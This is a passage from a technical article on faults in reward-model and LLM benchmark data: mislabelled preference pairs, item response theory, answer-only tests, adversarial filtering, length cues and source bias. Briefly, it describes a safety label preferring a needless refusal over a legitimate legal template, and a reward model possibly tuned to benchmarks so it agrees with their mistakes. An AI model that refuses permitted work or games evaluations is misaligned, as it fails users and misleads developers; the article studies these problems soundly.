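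| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Responses that fail a program's check | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | One model's answers that don't match the key | 14% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | Answers to altered prompts | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Requests for subtle errors | 10% |
| RM-Bench maths | One model's answers that don't match the known solution | 1–3% |

Some of the concise chosen responses in RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons are too short to do what the user asked. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the rejected response contains a working program. A reward model that scores the program higher is marked wrong, and a developer might mistake its correct choice for a bias towards length.

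The inserted error can also be trivial. In a pair about opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken dish, the error is calling the dish a soup instead of a curry. The rejected response gives a complete recipe with a more authentic spice paste, while the chosen recipe breaks off partway through. Land and Bikel classify this pair as subjective.

The models in the audit may themselves be biased towards long answers. Their instructions for judging preference pairs were to ignore length but also to prioritise "level of detail" along with accuracy and helpfulness, which could tip a close decision towards the longer response. This could explain some of the flags on pairs like the one about opor ayam, but it is a poor explanation for the pair about arrays, since the chosen response contains no program.

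Another way to make a wrong answer is to answer a slightly altered question, but the result can still be right for the original. In one RewardBench pair, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The rejected response was written for an altered version of the question, probably about prints that warp. Warping and detachment have similar causes, so its advice on glue, temperature and levelling the printer bed also answers the original question. The chosen response offers little more than "use a smooth printing surface".

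A mechanical rule for choosing the better response can fail too. Some older RewardBench labels follow GPT-4's scores, and in one pair GPT-4 scored a long list of Japanese business customs above a short, accurate one. The long list includes the claim that women are expected to lead business meetings, which reverses the usual custom. Safety labels sometimes mark a needless refusal as the better response. In one pair, the chosen response refuses to help draft a legal notice about a shared fence, while the rejected response provides a template and recommends consulting a lawyer.

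Benchmarks also inherit errors from their sources. A GSM8K question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer key is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options. JudgeBench took a physics problem from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the key had changed from 209.1 metres to 198.7 when the question was converted to ten options. One response in the JudgeBench pair gives 198.7 and the other gives 202.7. Both are wrong, but JudgeBench marks the first as correct.

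Some items have no single best answer. In one maths question, two of the four options are the same coordinates with different spacing. A RewardBench pair contains two reasonable slogans for an environmental charity, one plain and one poetic. Land and Bikel suggest that such pairs may be tolerable in training, where noise can average out, but a benchmark uses each label as ground truth.

### A reward model that agrees with the mistakes

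Wrong labels can help show why a model scores well. If a model judges responses by their quality, it should usually disagree with a wrong label. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks highly on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with 78 percent of the detected mislabels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38 percent for the other reward models. If a tenth of a benchmark's labels were wrong, this difference alone would add four percentage points to a model's score.

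Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The benchmark data may have leaked into the model's training set of 40 million pairs, which were drawn from public preference datasets. Or the developers may have tuned the model too closely to these benchmarks, for example by generating similar training data or by selecting the version with the best scores. We can't tell which explanation is right from the answers alone, and the developers have not released the training data for V2. A model could also have learned the same labelling rule from other data. Unusual agreement with bad labels is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove contamination.

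### When strong models share a mistake

The audit assumes that stronger models are more likely to agree with a correct label, but this may not hold when a distractor is unusually good. Weak models may guess at random, while strong models are capable enough to be misled by the same wrong answer. The method flagged six of 165 GPQA questions. Land and Bikel treat the keys to these questions as correct because two independent experts had to answer each question correctly. One of the six asks which data problems most often cause hidden errors in genomics. The key lists two problems, and the leading wrong answer lists the same two plus a third. The models' answers alone can't distinguish a distractor that fools strong models from a correct answer mislabeled as wrong, so someone has to check the item itself.

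Such shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of these questions. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, which can produce the pattern that the audit looks for. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models gave wrong answers to 160 questions from MMLU-Pro. On one of these questions all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. Either a bad answer key or a shared misconception could explain this agreement.

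A large panel may therefore contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. IRT allows for some items being harder for everyone, but it treats any remaining errors as independent. Land and Bikel acknowledge that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent test-takers.

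The estimates also depend on which models take part and how many. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that AI benchmarks usually have far more items and fewer test-takers than human exams, and that models' abilities may form clusters. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found in simulations that the uncertainty in an item's difficulty and discrimination fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again can reduce random variation in its answers, but it doesn't add another independent test-taker.

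### One ability or several?

Using a single ability score assumes that a model good at one part of a benchmark tends to be good at the rest. Land and Bikel's reward models only partly fit this assumption. They did better on preference benchmarks than their overall ability predicted, and worse on multiple-choice maths, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. A model's maths results can therefore affect how much weight its judgement gets on a pair of responses about recipes, even if it is a poor judge of recipes.

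Takayama and Shimizu measured how much of the variation in models' answers a single underlying dimension could explain in each subject of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Using up to 6,544 model entries per subject, they found that it explained 64 percent for high school psychology but only 26 percent for abstract algebra. In high school maths, 121 of 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, meaning they did not separate stronger models from weaker ones. The models had to choose an option without working through the problem first, so these results may partly reflect the test format.

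*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends *item factor analysis*, which looks for groups of items that models tend to get right or wrong together. It can help show whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or something else, such as a response to formatting. The analysis needs each model's answer to every item, not just an overall score.

### Choosing the most informative items

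Once a developer knows the items' difficulty and discrimination, a much shorter test may be enough. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues choose each new item according to the model's previous answers. They estimate the model's ability, give it the item that would reveal most about that ability, update the estimate and repeat. For the two-parameter curve, the *Fisher information* measures how much an item reveals:

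I = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item with a discrimination of 2 has an information value of 1 for a model with a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. A model whose ability is two units higher has a 98 percent chance, and the item's information value for that model is only 0.07.

Guessing lowers the information an item gives. The general formula for information is the square of the curve's slope divided by P(1 − P). For an item with a discrimination of 2 and a ceiling of 1, the information at θ = b is 0.33 with two responses and 0.60 with four. One item with four responses can therefore give almost as much information as two pairs, if all three rejected responses are plausible enough to keep the chance of a correct guess at 25 percent.

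Hofmann and colleagues tested the adaptive method on six models at different stages of training, using item parameters from 102 other models. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measured the same ability. With ten items per benchmark, the average error was 10.1 places for the adaptive method and 20.0 for accuracy on random items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so adaptive selection matters most for short tests. Separate ability scales for each benchmark also worked better than one scale for all six.

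The adaptive method avoided most mislabelled questions, even though it does not check labels. A random selection of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while the adaptive selection contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions often have low discrimination, so the method rarely chooses them. This result comes from knowledge questions and may not hold for preference data, where pairs that reward a shared shortcut can also have high discrimination, as in the stock-phrase example. The method would then tend to choose those pairs.

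The item parameters also need regular updates. Questions that none of the original models could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty. When a stronger model is tested, the test quickly reaches these questions, but their difficulty values don't show which are harder.

### Testing the judges

IRT can also be used to study a judge that gives scores instead of choosing between responses. The ability θ then becomes the quality of a response, and the judge is the measuring instrument. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the graded response model:

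P(score is at least k) = σ(α(θ − β_k))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a response has a 50 percent chance of receiving a score of k or more, and α measures how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. If α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, a response with a quality of 1.5 has an 88 percent chance of scoring at least 4.

The researchers gave seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each set of instructions in its original form and in three variants with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. A judge passed if its measurements varied by no more than 10 percent across these versions and at least 70 percent of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences rather than estimation error.

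None of the seven judges passed on every criterion. On helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer2, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed. No judge passed on any criterion for judging images, where small changes to the instructions had large effects. The same image judges had high reliability, between 0.80 and 0.96, when the instructions were held fixed, so checking them with only one set of instructions would have missed this sensitivity.

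A judge can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, for example by always giving longer responses higher scores. When Choi and colleagues compared the judges' scores with people's, the correlations were typically only 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images.

LLM judges and people also differ in what they find hard to assess. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compares eight human raters with 17 small open-weight models on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Its statistical model predicts each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness, the criterion and the rating scale. The paper defines "residual hardness" as the average distance between the actual and predicted ratings. A high value means that raters disagree or that something outside the statistical model affects their scores.

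The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of the residual hardness of individual criteria correlated at only 0.145. Using only expert raters and the larger models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. So a judge can rank summaries much as experts do and still be unreliable on cases that experts find easy.

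The largest difference was in consistency, meaning whether a summary agrees with the facts in its source. About 75 percent of these ratings counted as hard for the models, compared with 51 percent for people. For coherence, it was 35 percent for the models and 57 percent for people. If the same holds for preference pairs, a developer with limited time for human review should use more of it on pairs that differ in a factual detail, which is the kind of pair that inserting errors is meant to produce.

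## Wrong answers recognisable without the question

Even when every label in a dataset is correct, a model may be able to pick the better answer without reading the question. The reward model that penalised "That's a great question!" ranked all its held-out pairs correctly, and it would have done just as well with the prompts deleted. In the *partial-input test* for this problem, a model must pick the better answer from the answers alone. If the model clearly beats chance, something in the answers predicts the label.

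### How to run the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out four steps. For preference pairs, they are:

1. Choose what the model may see, in this case only the two responses.
2. Delete everything else from the training and test pairs.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training pairs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test pairs.

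The model has to be newly trained because one trained with prompts might fail without them only because the input is unfamiliar. Pairs that share a response should stay on the same side of the split, or the model can score well by remembering which response was chosen. Guessing gives 50 percent for a pair, or 25 percent for four options, only if the key is equally likely to be in each position. On 1,000 held-out pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 47 and 53 percent, so a score of 52 percent is consistent with guessing.

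Prompting a model is a quicker but less sensitive test than training one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B only the options from MMLU-Pro, which has ten per question. It chose the correct answer 23 percent of the time when prompted and 41 percent after fine-tuning on options from the same benchmark. A prompted model can use only cues it learned earlier, while a fine-tuned one can also learn the habits of whoever wrote the dataset. Reward models can learn these habits too, because they train on thousands of pairs, so the trained version is the better check on training data.

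The result also depends on whether the model receives the answers together. A judge that receives four responses at once can identify the one that differs, but a reward model scores each response separately and can't compare them. A test of data meant for a reward model should therefore score the responses separately.

### SWAG and adversarial filtering

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to remove traces of machine writing as they built *SWAG*, a dataset of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. In one, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The right endings came from real video captions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model answering the questions could learn to recognise human writing instead of learning what is likely to happen next.

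To prevent this, the researchers invented *adversarial filtering*, which keeps the wrong answers that a classifier finds hardest to recognise.

1. The generator writes 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, and nine of them form a provisional set.
2. The developer randomly assigns 80 percent of the captions to training and 20 percent to testing.
3. A classifier learns from the training captions to tell real endings from generated ones.
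4. For each test caption, the developer finds generated endings that the classifier scores below the real one, and replaces two of them with unused candidates that it scores higher.
5. The process repeats with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models based on style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings and removed gibberish. People answered 88 percent of the finished questions correctly, while the best models scored below 60 percent.

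The gap closed within months, when the language model BERT scored more than 86 percent. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT on reduced versions of the questions to find out how it had done so.

| What BERT saw | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Captions and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words in random order | 60.4% |
| Chance | 25% |

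Removing the captions lowered BERT's score by only 12 points. The score with shuffled words is even more revealing, because BERT could hardly judge whether an event made sense without a caption or word order. It could still exploit differences in vocabulary between the human captions and the machine's endings.

### Why filtering depends on the generator

Filtering can only select from what the generator has written. If one in 50 candidates could pass for human writing, a pool of 1,023 would contain about 20, more than enough to fill nine places. If only one in 1,000 could pass, the pool would contain about one, and recognisable endings would fill the other eight places however long the filtering continued. A better classifier makes this shortage worse because it recognises more of the candidates.

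HellaSwag demonstrated the limit by repeating the filtering with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy stopped falling at about 75 percent when the endings came from SWAG's older generator. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, it fell below 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

Zellers and colleagues then used GPT and BERT to build HellaSwag, which has 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles from WikiHow. People answered 95.6 percent correctly and BERT 47.3 percent. Filtering worked less well on longer endings. On the WikiHow questions, it reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35 percent with one-sentence endings, 40 percent with two sentences and 50 percent with three. They point out that a longer text gives the generator more opportunities to make a detectable mistake. Chatbot responses are often much longer than three sentences, so filtering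 would probably leave more detectable mistakes in them.

Filtering can also favour "wrong" answers that are right, since a classifier has trouble rejecting an ending that makes sense. Before human review, people got 60 percent of HellaSwag's video questions right. Crowd workers then replaced the generated endings that seemed realistic, and human accuracy rose to 94 percent. BERT's accuracy also rose, from 25.5 percent to 51.7 percent on the final test set. Much of the questions' apparent difficulty had probably come from faulty items.

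HellaSwag was hard for BERT, but some later models scored above chance on it without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from HellaSwag, the science benchmark ARC and the exam benchmark MMLU. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model significantly beat a baseline that always chose the most common answer position. The highest score was 58.5 percent, by Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, the only one of the three benchmarks where people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

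Results from three benchmarks can't prove that this mixture of writers is the cause, but two other checks are consistent with it. The models almost never beat the baseline when given the question with four blank options or four copies of the correct answer, so they had probably not memorised the answers. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when given each ending separately than when given all four together, which would be expected if each ending contains its own trace of who or what wrote it. The longer prompts with four endings may also have lowered their scores.

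### Recent results

Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the options from several benchmarks and tested it on held-out items. The raw scores are hard to compare because the number of options varies, so the last column adjusts them for guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This is the share of items a model would need to answer with certainty, guessing on the rest, to reach the same accuracy.

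| Benchmark | Who wrote the wrong options | Chance | Accuracy without the question | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | A model | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | A model | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | People | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro | People and a model | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with models | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | People | 25% | 39% | 19% |

On MMMU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions about images, the fine-tuned model scored 51 percent without the image or the question. It scored 61 percent on a version of MMLU that a language model had written from source documents, compared with 39 percent on the original. Chandak and colleagues conclude that model-written options seem to make the problem worse. The MMLU comparison supports this, but TruthfulQA shows that human authors can leave strong cues too.

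GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag. Given only the answer options, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model scored higher. A developer who tested the correction only by prompting would have thought it had reduced the problem.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, has also been revised. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without the question. One available trick was to pick the odd one out. In *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's developers introduced a version with two options, matched in format and length where possible. That removed the odd one out, but Qwen3-4B's score of 83 percent was on this new version.

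Adding distractors can cause other faults. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language-model judges to check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks for shortcuts, breaches of 19 rules for writing exam questions, and copies of the item online. They also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, whose developers had GPT-4 Turbo write extra distractors to make the questions harder. In MMLU, 7 percent of items had implausible distractors and 10 percent had more than one correct answer. In MMLU-Pro, the figures were 17 and 22 percent. In one MMLU-Pro item about the change in an atomic number, the answer marked correct is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change". Models score lower on this item because they are split between two right answers.

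The added distractors made items more likely to be faulty, but their number alone could explain the increase, so these figures don't show that GPT-4 Turbo writes worse distractors than people do. An item with nine distractors has three times as many chances of containing a bad one as an item with three. If MMLU-Pro's distractors were as good as MMLU's, and faults occurred independently, the two shares would still have risen to about 20 and 27 percent.

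### From a high score to a flaw

Researchers often treat a high score on the partial-input test as proof of bad data. The argument has five steps.

1. A model that saw only the answers beat chance on held-out items.
2. The answers therefore contain information about the label.
3. Which answer is better depends on the question, so the answers alone can't legitimately reveal it.
4. The information must therefore come from an artifact.
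5. A model that sees the whole item will use this artifact instead of the intended skill, so the data is flawed.

The second step follows from the first if the training and test items are properly separated. The third is much less certain, because a model may be able to work out the question and because some answers are bad whatever the question was. The fifth is a prediction about how models behave, so it needs its own evidence.

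### Working out the question

One item in *BenchMarker* has the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. It might instead infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and choose the soda can for that reason. This second route uses the knowledge that the item is meant to test.

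*Artifacts or Abduction* provides evidence that models can infer a question from its answer options. The researchers had Llama 2 write a question to fit the options from an ARC item and then answer its own question. They examined 43 cases in which the model picked the correct option and its question had an answer among the options. In 42 percent of them, the model's question meant the same as the original. In the rest, the model found the correct option while answering a different question.

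BenchMarker uses the same idea to separate the two cases. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see only the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and guess the question. A judge model then compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer and the questions don't match. The best judge agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of items.

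On TruthfulQA, the three models could answer 83 percent of the items from the options alone, but only 6 percent still counted as shortcuts after this check. The drop makes sense because an answer such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine" practically restates its question.

But the 6 percent may be too low. A model may guess the question correctly without using it to choose the answer. It may also have memorised the question, since Balepur and colleagues found 47 percent of TruthfulQA's items online. And prompting three models can't reveal every cue that a model could learn in training.

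*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-option TruthfulQA with a classifier that can't infer the question, because its only inputs are six numbers for each answer: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of those words, and how varied they are. It still classified 68.9 percent of the answers correctly. Negation was the most useful cue. According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. So TruthfulQA's answers can reveal their questions and also contain cues that a classifier can use without understanding the text.

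### Quality that is visible without the prompt

A response can be bad whatever the prompt was. "25 percent of 80 is 25" is false in reply to any question, and a response that contradicts itself or breaks off mid-sentence is usually poor. A good reward model should therefore beat chance on many preference pairs even without the prompts. SWAG describes a similar problem with events. Riding a horse using a hose is unlikely in any video, so SWAG filters the endings for style and does not try to remove differences in how likely the events are.

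Comparing several blind models helps narrow down what gives the answer away. A strong language model may use facts, logic and style, but the classifier in *Judging by the Cover* has no access to facts or logic, so its success is better evidence of an artifact. Shuffling the words, as in the SWAG experiment, removes most of the content but keeps the vocabulary. Neither method is perfect. Namjoo and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so "no" is often factually correct as well as a stylistic cue.

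Whether a result is good therefore depends on how the developer made the pairs. If the wrong responses contain false statements, accuracy above 50 percent is expected. If both responses are sound and differ only in whether they follow the prompt's instructions, the blind model's accuracy should be close to 50 percent, and a much higher score is a clear warning.

### Do models use the cues?

Models that have not trained on a benchmark often seem to ignore its shortcuts when they can see the question. Models scored very similarly on the old and new multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, which suggests that they had not been exploiting shortcuts in the old one. In the BenchMarker audit, removing the items with shortcuts left the ranking of ten models unchanged, and pooled accuracy was 77 percent both with and without shortcuts. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models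 by up to two places, so poor writing distorted the ranking more than shortcuts did.

Training is different because a model learns to use any cue that predicts the label. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on 131 questions where the false answer had the negation, hedging and extra length that usually mark a true one. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 27 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Cues that do little harm in a benchmark can therefore do much more harm in training data.

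### Artifacts that the test misses

A model that scores close to chance when it sees only part of the input doesn't show that a dataset is clean. Feng and colleagues proved this with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together identified the right label, but neither did alone. In the most extreme version, which contained only the code words, a model that saw one word could do no better than guess, while a model that saw both could get every label right without understanding anything.

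Real data can have weaker versions of this problem. BERT scored 70.1 percent on SNLI when it saw only the second sentence, and 74.6 percent when it also saw the last noun of the first. With that noun, BERT solved 15 percent of the items it had previously got wrong. In one example, the noun is "camera" and the second sentence is about a boy crying. Children near cameras in the training data were mostly smiling, so the model predicts a contradiction. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact, although the link between cameras and smiles is also a small piece of real knowledge.

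Rejected responses written for altered questions can have the same kind of artifact, because they may share fewer words with the original prompt. A blind model doesn't see the prompt and can't measure this overlap, so it may score 50 percent even if a reward model that sees the prompt relies on the overlap.

Reversed pairs, such as those from *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, are designed so that a model that can't see the prompt scores 50 percent, but they can still contain an artifact. Suppose people wrote the original prompts, a machine wrote the new ones, and a strong model wrote the responses chosen for the original prompts. A reward model could then rank every pair correctly by preferring the strong model's style after a human prompt and the other style after a machine prompt, without checking whether the responses follow the instructions.

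Building the partial-input test into generation doesn't remove this limitation. SWAG's filters couldn't detect its wrong endings, yet a stronger model that saw the whole question answered most of the dataset's questions correctly. Feng and colleagues warn that such filtering may produce data just difficult enough to pass the filter.

### Answer length in HaluEval

HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. For its question-answering section, HaluEval prompted ChatGPT to hallucinate wrong answers. These average 11.2 words, while the right answers average 2.3.

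*Chainpoll* (2023), a paper on a hallucination detector, noted the problem early and left HaluEval out of its tests. It reports that 90 percent of HaluEval's right answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5 percent of the hallucinated ones. On a balanced set, rejecting every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore be right 92.5 percent of the time. The paper argues that this kind of success would not carry over to detecting the mistakes that models make naturally.

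Namjoo and colleagues measured the cues with the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). A classifier using their six features scored 0.973 on HaluEval's questions and 0.715 on TruthfulQA. The problem has also spread to the benchmark HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval. On MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with a model's hallucinated answers, the AUC was 0.821. Length alone gave 0.710 there, so matching the lengths would have removed only part of the difference.

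Length can also help detect errors in answers that were not deliberately written to be wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined ordinary answers from Llama and Mistral models to three sets of questions and found that simple measures of length could detect hallucinations about as well as much more elaborate methods. A detector may therefore have some reason to consider length, but a rule fitted to HaluEval's fivefold difference would reject almost any full-sentence answer.

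### Human and machine solutions in RewardBench

The mathematics pairs in *RewardBench* (2024) have a different source of artifacts. The chosen solution is a reference answer written by a person, and the rejected one is a failed attempt by a version of GPT-4. People often skip steps when they write a solution, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps than the incorrect ones. A reward model could therefore rank the pairs by recognising terse human writing, without checking the mathematics.

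*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH to reduce this difference. For each of 483 problems, GPT-4 rewrote the human solution in its own style, and various models supplied nine wrong solutions. A reward model succeeds only if it scores the right solution above all nine. According to *AceMath* (2024), accuracy on the RewardBench pairs had passed 95 percent, but most reward models scored about 30 percent or less on RewardMATH.

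Much of that drop may come from the stricter scoring. A reward model with an independent 87.5 percent chance of scoring the correct solution above each wrong one would score it above all nine on only 30 percent of problems. The change in rankings is better evidence. One of the top reward models on RewardBench scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that had come last on RewardBench, and stricter scoring alone is unlikely to cause that reversal.

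Kim and colleagues also used the reward models to improve the answers of other models. The results correlated strongly with the reward models' scores on RewardMATH but hardly at all with their scores on RewardBench. The artifact is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that RewardMATH compares each right solution with more wrong ones. Annotation errors may also contribute, since RewardMATH's project page cites a finding that about 20 percent of the annotations in the data behind RewardBench's pairs are incorrect.

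In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), Kim and colleagues recommend minimising every difference between chosen and rejected responses except correctness. Liu and colleagues drew the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench from a single model, and the chosen and rejected responses in them already differ little in length.

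## Whether reward models learn quality or the source of a response

Even when a classifier can pick the better answer without seeing the question, a reward model that sees the prompt may not rely on the same cues. With synthetic negatives, the main worry is that the reward model learns the *source* of a response (the model, person or procedure that produced it) instead of its quality. The argument that source cues do harm has four premises.

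1. The source of a response predicts its label in the training data.
2. A model can identify the source from the text.
3. Training teaches the reward model to use source cues in place of quality.
4. This reliance costs accuracy when source and label part.

Suppose a strong model wrote the better response in 90 percent of the pairs and a weak model wrote it in the other 10 percent. A reward model that has learned only to recognise and prefer the strong model's writing scores 90 percent on held-out pairs, but it misjudges every pair in which the weak model's response is better.

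The evidence is stronger for some of the four premises than for others. Several studies of reward models have found that who wrote a response affects its score. The best experiment on whether source cues reduce accuracy used a search model, not a reward model.

### When the source predicts the label

Anyone who knows how a dataset was built can check the first premise by counting how often a response's source predicts its label. The source always predicts the label in the Qwen3 pairs used to train Olmo 3, but it cannot do so in JudgeBench, because the same model wrote both responses in each pair.

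Many datasets fall in between. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared drawing the four responses to each prompt at random from a pool of models with taking all four from the same model. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the versions correlated at more than 0.85. Random drawing probably means that weaker models supply more of the inaccurate responses, but not enough to make the test noticeably easier. Mixing sources therefore seems fairly harmless if no source is closely tied to one label.

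### Traces of the generator

In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of machine writing in training data for a *retriever*, a search model that finds documents relevant to a query. A retriever learns from relevant documents and from *hard negatives*, which look relevant but don't answer the query. Developers usually mine hard negatives by running an existing search tool and taking high-ranking documents that nobody has marked as relevant, but they can also have a language model write them.

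For each of 2,000 Chinese search queries, the researchers collected one relevant document, 15 mined negatives and three generated negatives. They converted all the texts into embeddings and clustered them without information about their sources. About 24 percent of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained only generated negatives. No cluster contained only queries, only relevant documents or only mined negatives.

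The researchers then used a language model to compare the generated negatives inside and outside these clusters. Overly general content was 25 percentage points more common inside the clusters, and drifting off topic was 14 points more common. The negatives outside more often contained a specific wrong fact, such as the wrong person or date. A vague passage is both a poor answer and a sign of machine writing, so the clusters reflect quality as well as source.

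The problem also varied from run to run. Over three rounds of generation, 1,085 queries had a negative in one of these clusters at least once, but only 281 had one in all three. Reading the output of a single run would therefore miss some of the queries prone to the problem.

### How reward models respond to the writer

Reward models don't see the writer's name, so if the writer affects their scores, they must be picking up something in the text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models favour text that is typical of particular language models. They first measured how predictable a response y to a prompt x is for a language model m:

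s_m = log P_m(y | x) / number of bytes in y

Some text is predictable for every model, so they subtracted the median score of the other nine language models in their panel:

Δs_m = s_m − median score of the other models

If a response scores −0.60 with m and the median is −0.65, Δs_m is +0.05, so the response is more typical of m than of the others.

Fein and colleagues correlated this measure with the reward models' scores for 4,800 responses from a dataset with 24 writers. The average size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which means style was associated with about 1 percent of the variance in reward ranks. For individual language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4 to 16 percent of the variance. A reward model at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard was about as sensitive to style as a much older one.

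These effects are mostly small, and they don't separate style from quality, since text typical of a good model may score well because it is good.

Malik and colleagues dealt with this problem by having different reward models rank the same responses. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own base model, or its family, higher than the other reward models did. All of them should rank a better answer higher, so quality alone can't explain the difference.

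The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The training data also had an effect, since reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on another dataset did. Some of the preference comes from the base model, so balancing the sources in the training pairs would probably not remove all of it.

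### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues studied which pairs a reward model gets right only after training on them. They used a measure called *counterfactual memorisation*:

memorisation = P(correct when the pair was in training) − P(correct when it was left out)

The researchers trained reward models on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair included in 20 and left out of five. A pair's memorisation is its average Bradley–Terry probability under the models trained with it, minus the average under those trained without it. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.60, memorisation is 0.35. The researchers kept all of a user's pairs on the same side of each split, so a reward model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair.

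The identity of the model that wrote a response can be a cue in only one of the two datasets, PRISM. It has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, and the first responses in each conversation come from 21 models. The part of Community Alignment that the researchers used has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, and a single Llama model wrote all the responses.

To find out what the reward models relied on, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, including length, politeness and refusals, and added information about the users and writers. They then trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores. The network explained 39 percent of the scores' variance in PRISM and 33 percent in Community Alignment.

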